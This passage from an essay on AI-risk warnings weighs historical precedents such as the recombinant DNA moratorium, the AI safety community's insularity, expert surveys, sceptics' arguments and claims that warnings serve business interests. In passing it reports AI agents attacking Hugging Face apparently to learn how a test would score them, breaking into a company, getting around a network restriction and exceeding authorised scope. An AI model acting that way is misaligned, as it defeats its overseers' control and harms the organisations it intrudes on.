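Boyer considers several explanations. The 1963 treaty gave an impression of progress, and relations with the Soviet Union did improve, so some of the relief was reasonable. Underground tests produced little for television to show. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders, which made atomic technology seem less threatening. Nuclear strategy also became the work of a small group of civilian experts at research institutes, whom one critic called "the new priesthood". The political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the public could no longer usefully debate the subject because it lacked the knowledge to judge.

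The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued instead that people suppress their feelings about a threat too terrible to face, a response he called "psychic numbing". Boyer found this suggestive but incomplete, because constant numbing cannot explain why people became alarmed in some years and not in others.

Polls about AI show the same pattern, with attention changing more than opinion. Surveys from 1945 to the 1980s found that ordinary Americans' beliefs about nuclear war hardly changed, although their interest in it rose and fell sharply. A fall in concern after the White House accord of September 2026 would likewise be weak evidence that the danger had shrunk. The accord, like the treaty, could reassure people while the companies continued much of what had worried them.

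### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the work at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, and a microbiologist there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack pointed out that the virus could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). He feared that its genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use constantly and that lives in the human gut. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

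Berg was not sure his staff would be safe, so he put off the experiment. Others moved ahead with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen and the biochemist Herbert Boyer had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where they worked and multiplied. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls the moratorium the first of its kind in the history of science.

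About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976. These matched each type of experiment to a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and compulsory showers. They also required some researchers to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

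The NIH soon began to relax these rules. Researchers had tested a worrying case by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria, and they found that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most experiments. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without documented harm to public health, and that those who had seen no risk were apparently right.

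Accidents did not become more common after the NIH loosened its strict rules. If the rules had been holding back a serious danger, they should have, which suggests a false alarm rather than a disaster that precautions prevented. The scientists of 1974 could not have known this, and their pause lasted only months, so their caution did little harm.

Critics objected less to the pause than to who had decided on it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, regards scientists' belief in their right to regulate themselves as the central theme of the affair. People still fought over the research for about five years in town meetings, courts and Congress. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT until a board of ordinary residents had studied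 it, and the board then let it go ahead with a few extra conditions. Congress passed none of the bills it considered.

Other critics said the meeting had ignored biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg replies that those possibilities were still remote, whereas scientists were already planning the experiments that might endanger laboratory workers. That is a fair reason to leave them off the agenda of a three-day meeting. But he also says the participants had a stake in not leaving the rules to other people. Gieryn would call this protecting their autonomy, and it is close to what Kennedy suspected.

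*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes from the start of gene cloning. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium that both men had called for. This doesn't show that either man was insincere, since a person can think a technique is both valuable and risky.

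Berg doubts that the Asilomar approach would work for later controversies. In his view, it succeeded because the researchers raised the issue themselves, acted quickly and reached agreement before a permanent opposition had formed. AI meets only the first of these conditions. Its opposing camps have argued for years, and companies have invested heavily. The NIH could also withdraw grants from scientists who broke its rules, while no single funder has that power over AI companies.

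### The AI safety community as an epistemic community

People who worry about AI have studied these precedents. Katja Grace wrote a detailed history of Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and which did much to start research on AI catastrophe. The AI safety community fits Haas's definition less clearly than the biologists of 1975 did, because people disagree over whether its expertise deserves recognition.

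Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published the best-known study of the community in the journal First Monday in 2024. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, hosted a talk by Ahmed during the research. The team studied how the community forms and maintains itself by examining four of the practices it uses to recruit people and produce knowledge. The study describes the field's culture and does not test whether its beliefs are true.

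The four practices were building an online community through forums and career advice, forecasting when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause disaster, publishing technical research papers, and holding prize competitions for ideas or results. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these practices reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book and finds forums where people debate the future of AI. She takes a job at a technology company to reduce the risk, and in her spare time reads safety papers that the same community has posted online.

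Their main criticism is that this culture mixes moral convictions with claims to knowledge. A forecast that catastrophe is likely may look like a neutral finding, but the forecasters may have entered the field because they already thought catastrophe was the most important problem. Members then carry the forecast into companies, universities and government. Money helped the ideas spread, especially money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded many of the community's projects before it went bankrupt in 2022.

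The community's response was muted. One member complained that the study's introduction described what the researchers did but didn't make clear what they found. A stronger reply is that most successful fields have career advice, forums and prizes, and that cancer researchers also recruit students who already care about cancer. A field should be judged by whether contrary evidence can change its members' minds.

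In September 2022 FTX's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger from AI, in either direction. This suggests that people who warn about AI are sometimes open to being proved wrong, since few dogmatic groups pay people to refute them. However, the fund's own staff would have decided whether they had been persuaded, and FTX collapsed within two months.

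The basic worry is also older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a catastrophe in which machines come to dominate people. The practices Ahmed and her colleagues describe cannot explain how Wiener came to this concern, though they may explain why so many people now work on the problem.

### Insularity

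A later article, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, is about how well the field checks its own work. It describes researchers who get training, find funding and publish without leaving a small social world centred on London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One funder with roots in effective altruism, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving also provides most of Transformer's funding.

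Researchers give practical reasons for avoiding academic journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the leading edge of AI is like three years elsewhere. Universities cannot afford to train the largest models, and overworked reviewers increasingly pass papers to ChatGPT. A forum post can draw detailed criticism within hours. But David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave him less impressive reasons, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

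The membership rules of the AI Alignment Forum, where many of these researchers publish, are a very literal case of boundary work. New members must win significant trust from existing ones, usually by posting good work on the related forum LessWrong. The moderators say that working on AI alignment for a living does not by itself qualify someone for membership.

The main danger of insularity is that people with similar hopes and fears will interpret ambiguous results the same way. Transformer cites researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Some of the ape researchers believed that chimpanzees were forming sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of Nim's signs copied what his trainers had just signed. The critics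 of the scheming studies want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

This is a good reason to discount some laboratory demonstrations of AI misbehaviour, but it applies less to the intrusions of 2026, which happened outside any test designed to elicit scheming and left victims with their own records. The community also disagrees more than the charge of groupthink implies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called one research method's popularity in the community "misguided". Bias can also favour optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company demanded much less evidence for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

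### Who counts as a safety expert

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing or using AI, including work on biased algorithms or breaches of privacy. They think most safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet in practice many reserve the name for work on catastrophes. The label matters because governments invite "AI safety experts" to advise them, and a narrow definition leaves out specialists in present harms.

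One can agree with this and still want a separate name for research on existential risk, since a person who studies biased hiring software may know little about containing rogue agents, and vice versa. Expertise in one danger does not give someone special authority on all the others.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers share more concerns than their quarrels suggest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics with those of 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that people already suffer, and the safety papers more with risks from capabilities AI might develop. Concerns about secrecy, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance appeared in both.

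Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to decide for themselves which papers counted as AI ethics and which as AI safety. They took the ethics papers from two academic conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to it, so for safety they built on an earlier collection and added papers from 35 laboratories and organisations and from individual researchers. They left out blog posts, where much of the newest safety work appears, so their choice of papers could explain some of the contrast.

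### How far the concern reaches

The AI safety community's insularity would be a strong objection to its warnings if nobody outside it feared catastrophe. Surveys of AI researchers in general help check whether others do, although the best-known ones come from AI Impacts, whose leader, Grace, also wrote the history of Asilomar.

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, whatever their subject. The 5 per cent median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment came from this survey. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from human failure to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. That is odd, because an outcome cannot be less likely than one of the ways it could happen. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least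 a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Even so, about 68 per cent of these experts thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. More of them were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes (86 per cent) and about AI worsening inequality (71 per cent) than gave extinction a high probability. The same was true of the public.

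The survey drew responses from 2,778 people, about 15 per cent of those invited, who may have been unusually worried. The invitations gave few hints about the content, which should have limited this problem. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association for AI researchers, said he had declined to take part because many questions reflected the viewpoint of people worried about existential risk.

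A simple calculation shows how much could depend on those who didn't reply. Take the lowest figure, 38 per cent, and suppose that nobody who ignored the survey shared that level of concern. The share among everyone invited would be:

0.15 × 0.38 = 0.057, or about 6 per cent

If everyone who ignored the survey shared the concern, the total would be 0.057 + 0.85, or about 91 per cent. Neither that figure nor the minimum of about 6 per cent is plausible, but the survey alone doesn't show where the true figure lies between them. Even 6 per cent of the roughly 20,000 people invited would be about 1,200 researchers, probably too many for one tight social circle.

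There is reason to doubt the respondents' skill at forecasting. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance of every occupation being fully automatable only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so a gap of 69 years suggests that many answers were rough impressions. The survey is good evidence that worry about extinction had spread well beyond the AI safety community by 2023, but its estimates of how likely extinction is deserve little weight.

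Company employees know things that conference authors don't, but they have often had reasons to keep quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories listed dangers ranging from inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, and asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent staff from criticising them over risks. Until recently, OpenAI had told some departing staff that they could lose their shares in the company if they refused to sign such a contract. Thirteen signatures don't show how common these concerns were among thousands of employees, but because of such contracts, the others' silence doesn't show that they were unconcerned.

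### Experts who disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun thinks this fear is badly mistaken. Credentials alone cannot settle the question, so the dissenters' reasons matter more than their number.

LeCun argues that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well, so they will not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2024 he said that before worrying about how to control machines much smarter than people, researchers needed at least a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He expects more capable systems to arrive gradually and engineers to build in limits as they go. He also thinks people wrongly assume that intelligence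 brings a desire to dominate, a desire he says humans have because they evolved as a social species.

LeCun's point about domination is a better answer to some films than to the AI safety community. Bostrom and others argue that a system with almost any goal could have a reason to gain resources or avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently only trying to better understand how a test would score them. LeCun's doubts about language models matter more to the dispute because they bear on how soon dangerous systems could exist, but they are less reassuring if someone builds a better design. He has left Meta to start a company that is trying to build one.

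Marcus shares much of LeCun's scepticism about language models but almost none of his confidence in the industry. He has argued for years that language models make things up and fail in unfamiliar situations, and that reliable AI will need to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He sees the unreliability itself as a danger, because companies release such systems to millions of people anyway. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He considers extinction very unlikely, partly because people are numerous, resourceful and spread across the planet, but he wants strict regulation.

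Bender's objection begins with an argument she and the linguist Alexander Koller made in 2020, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to advise, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

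Bender thinks people who fear such a system have mistaken fluent text for a mind. Her argument is a useful warning against reading intentions into what a chatbot writes. It is less convincing as an argument about the limits of what AI can do, because Mythos succeeded at most of the expert-level hacking tasks in the British tests. A system that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it understands the task in her sense. She also claims that talk of extinction takes attention from people AI is already harming, and this would remain a serious criticism even if the systems turned out to be very capable.

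## Whether warnings serve business and political interests

Critics who say that fear of AI serves the industry often treat three claims as one. Bender's is that warnings draw attention away from companies' present conduct. The others are that warnings raise a company's value and that they lead to rules that keep out competitors. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. The claims about attention and rules conflict to some extent, because a company that wants people to forget about its present conduct takes a risk when it asks Congress to regulate it.

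### Marketing

Richard Seymour made the marketing claim without qualification in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), eight days after Coxon resigned. He argued that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, thinks most people who warned that AGI was near meant well, but gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the American government that language models were vital to the nation's survival. When Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth turned on him and signed a contract with the more compliant Altman. Marcus suspects that the hype made Hegseth more aggressive, in which case the publicity hurt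 Anthropic as well as helping it.

If warnings work as marketing, investors should value a company more highly because of them. Anthropic was worth about $380 billion when it announced Mythos in April 2026 and $965 billion by September, while its leaders were issuing some of the industry's gravest warnings. But better models and more paying customers would also have raised its value. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that investment led to the warnings in the earlier boom, because ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk.

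Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, conceded that AI stocks fell in September during the latest round of warnings. That counts against the claim that the warnings are marketing. But the fall is weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, since both were still preparing to list their shares in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

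The behaviour of big investors is more informative. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, and they have spent tens of millions of dollars opposing the kind of regulation that people who warn about AI want. They would have less reason to do this if they thought the warnings made them richer, although they could welcome the publicity and still dislike the rules.

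Some AI companies have paused work, which costs them more money than issuing a warning. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around a network restriction, OpenAI announced a wider pause. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

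OpenAI's decision to shelve the new model is hard to explain as advertising, even though the company got a great deal of attention in 2019 for holding back GPT-2. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it wrote too convincingly, which could be a selling point. It shelved the new model for exceeding its instructions, which would not make the model more attractive to a business that wants software to handle its accounts. OpenAI was also giving up sales shortly before it hoped to sell shares.

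The pauses are therefore strong evidence against the idea that the warnings are only salesmanship, but weaker evidence of good character. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, a senator was investigating, and OpenAI's lawyers would have wanted it to show that it had acted. The August pauses also lasted only weeks.

Another version of the marketing claim fits these facts better. A company may gain by looking more careful than its rivals, because banks and hospitals want a supplier they can trust. Warnings and pauses would both help it look careful. This is hard to test, since a company that really was careful would do the same things.

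### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked as a regulator in Washington, published a short article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, in 1983. The title refers to laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought selling alcohol on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. The two groups did not need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could share their profits with politicians who kept it.

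Air pollution is a more recent example. In the late 1970s the American government in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted clean air, while mining interests in the eastern states, where the coal is high in sulphur, wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal. The pollution was real, but the rule cost more than it needed to. Yandle's idea helps to explain why a rule takes a particular form, but it doesn't show whether the Baptists are right about the harm.

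Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed AI was dangerous, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if government approval protected a few companies from start-ups and open-source software. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too. In his view, the bootleggers usually win, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress passed reforms meant to rein in the biggest banks and those banks grew even bigger.

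Andreessen was objecting to a real proposal. A month earlier, Altman had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. Established firms have often used licences to keep out competitors, but Altman also said the rules should not hold back small companies and open-source projects. Andreessen had a financial interest too, since his firm invests in AI companies that would prefer light rules.

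Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In October 2025, the White House and Anthropic argued publicly over whether the company was attempting it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, had published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, saying he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory. On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI "czar", replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes the post as the peak of a frustration that had been building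 for months.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, and Amodei rebutted the charge a week later (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei pointed out that the company had supported a California law that largely spared smaller companies, and that many start-ups were Anthropic's customers.

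### Who backed the bills

Sacks's charge implies that large AI companies backed the state bills and that the bills would burden small developers. Regulation can easily burden small firms more than large ones, because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever the firm's size. If a rule cost every developer $2 million a year, for example, that would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 40 per cent for a start-up with sales of $5 million.

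The three best-known state bills on severe risks from AI were written to avoid this problem.

| Bill | Developers with the main duties | What companies and investors did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Those whose models cost more than $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. | The governor vetoed it |
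| SB 53, California, 2025 | Those with very large models and annual revenue above $500 million | Anthropic endorsed it. Industry trade groups opposed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. | It became law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | In its final version, those with very large models and annual revenue above $500 million | Anthropic supported it. A political network funded by Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president later campaigned against its co-author. | It takes effect in January 2027 |

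Most large companies fought these bills or tried to soften them. Anthropic supported rules that would apply to itself and exempt nearly all start-ups. The simple version of the regulatory capture charge therefore fits this evidence poorly.

Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly. Some built their products on models that Meta gave away, and feared that SB 1047 would make Meta stop. Exempting small firms would not have prevented that. Colorado's 2024 AI law applied to much smaller businesses than these three bills, but it dealt with discriminatory decisions, so fear of extinction probably does not explain it.

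Anthropic may also gain an advantage over other large companies. It already publishes safety plans, so a law requiring them would create less work for it than for a rival without them. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It is reasonable to suspect this motive behind Anthropic's support for the bills, though a company that sincerely wanted safety plans would also publish its own and ask for the same law.

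Amodei's call for companies to coordinate on how fast they develop AI gives more support to the charge that warnings serve business interests than any of the bills do. If competitors agree to slow down, each can spend less without falling behind the others, which is why such agreements are usually suspect under competition law. The agreement would also hurt the leaders, because companies outside it would have time to catch up.

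Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it, which critics will miss if they look for capture only in calls for more regulation. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reported that the nonprofit arm of the network that campaigned against the RAISE Act's co-author has urged Congress to override state AI laws. A light national law that cancelled stricter state ones would serve the companies it governed at least as well as a licensing scheme would.

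### Distraction

Lennard, who writes for The Intercept, argues that whatever executives really believe, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that people already know about. She finds the timing suspicious, because the September warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) puts much of the blame on journalists who repeat round-number estimates of extinction risk without asking for evidence.

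The argument that talk of an AI doomsday distracts from present risks was already common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial from that year that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords later called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

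In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction distract ordinary people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

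In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi gave one group five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms such as biased decisions, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

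The next table gives the average effect of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if there were no real effects, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

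| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Warnings about extinction made people take existential risk more seriously, but there was no consistent sign that they took present harms less seriously. In every group of the third experiment, participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

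In the second experiment, by contrast, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). The third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, praised the study and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind before it appeared.

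The experiment cannot show much about lawmakers or funders. Participants rated each harm on its own scale, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, but a legislator with time for one hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among harms. Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure what months of news coverage do to people, or which experts governments invite. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the study counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

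The evidence from institutions is mixed. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. About a day later, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on society. Critics have a better case in Britain, where three of the four discussions about risks at the government's AI summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. In 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias.

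The American elections of November 2026 tested Lennard's suspicion about timing. If the September warnings had drawn attention away from data centres, opposition to them should have weakened. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Opposition clearly did not collapse, though it might have been even stronger without the warnings.

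Executives may also distract lawmakers by resisting binding regulation and offering to regulate themselves, a possibility that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* takes more seriously. This could delay action on present harms whether or not anybody mentions extinction, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is open to that objection.

### Who gains from dismissal

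Like Huang, Shyam Sankar is a sceptic with something to gain from a calm public. Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, said that predictions of human extinction have "no rooting in a technical reality", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). Palantir sells AI software, and its chief executive and one of its co-founders back Leading the Future, the political network that campaigned against the RAISE Act's co-author.

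Leading the Future, a group of super PACs, started in August 2025, and a rival network, Public First, followed within months. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they stay independent of the candidates. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which used Public First's own figures for that group's spending.

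| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent funders | Andreessen, Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic and Amodei |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives a different total for AI super PACs' spending, $79 million, because it covers only House and Senate races. Donors also gave much more to politics than these networks spent. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to help Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state races, according to the Los Angeles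 Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

The side that wants more regulation was well funded. By its own figures, Public First outspent Leading the Future, and Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) noted in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. That condition has limited force, because a donation for one purpose can free up other money for another.

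The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York. Sledge found that they spent $21.3 million on his primary, about two-fifths of their total primary spending. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

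Very little of this money paid for arguments about whether AI is dangerous. Leading the Future planned from the start to advertise on subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if that meant never mentioning AI. Public First's side was no more open about AI, and one of its advertisements for a Utah congresswoman quoted Trump's praise of her. The spending is good evidence that AI companies and investors care a great deal about regulation, but weak evidence that money has created either alarm about AI or dismissal of its dangers.

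OpenAI's case shows why it is hard to infer a company's motives from its donations. Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to a network that opposes strict rules. OpenAI says it is independent of that network. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after many employees objected, and in October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

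Politicians have interests of their own. Trump has allies and donors who want data centres built quickly. Democrats won seats in November by attacking technology companies, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Candidates therefore now have a reason to sound alarmed. Most of them campaigned on data centres and jobs, though Senator Jon Ossoff also attacked billionaires who build bunkers and warn that their own products could cause extinction.

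### How far to discount an interested witness

A listener who cannot check a warning has to ask how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger. The odds method used earlier for past scares also works here. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a listener starts with a 10 per cent probability that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert would warn about it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. The warning is therefore nine times as likely if the danger is real, and the odds become:

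(1 × 9) : 9 = 9 : 9

That is a probability of 50 per cent. Now suppose that the expert profits from alarm, and would give the same warning 60 per cent of the time even if there were no danger. The warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real (90 ÷ 60), so the odds become:

(1 × 1.5) : 9 = 1.5 : 9

The probability is now 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 14 per cent. The expert's interest makes the warning much weaker evidence, but the listener should still be slightly more worried than before hearing it. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the expert were more likely to give it when there was no danger, which would be very odd.

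Reassurance works in the same way.

| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a disinterested expert | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| A warning from someone who profits from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Reassurance from a disinterested expert | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Reassurance from someone who profits from calm | 60% | 90% | 7% |

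Nobody knows the true percentages for Amodei or Huang. Someone who thinks Amodei would warn about AI whatever the evidence should learn almost nothing from his warnings, and the same goes for Huang's reassurances.

Warnings from more people with a stake in the matter add evidence only if those people judge independently. Five independent warnings, each 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, would raise the probability that it is real from 10 to about 46 per cent. If all five people work for the same company and repeat its view, their warnings count for little more than one, and the probability stays near 14 per cent.

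A warning deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Suppose that if the danger were real, there would be a 30 per cent chance of Huang saying that AI might kill everyone, and if it were not, only a 1 per cent chance. His warning would then raise the same listener's estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to about 77 per cent.

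## Whether warning about AI brings status

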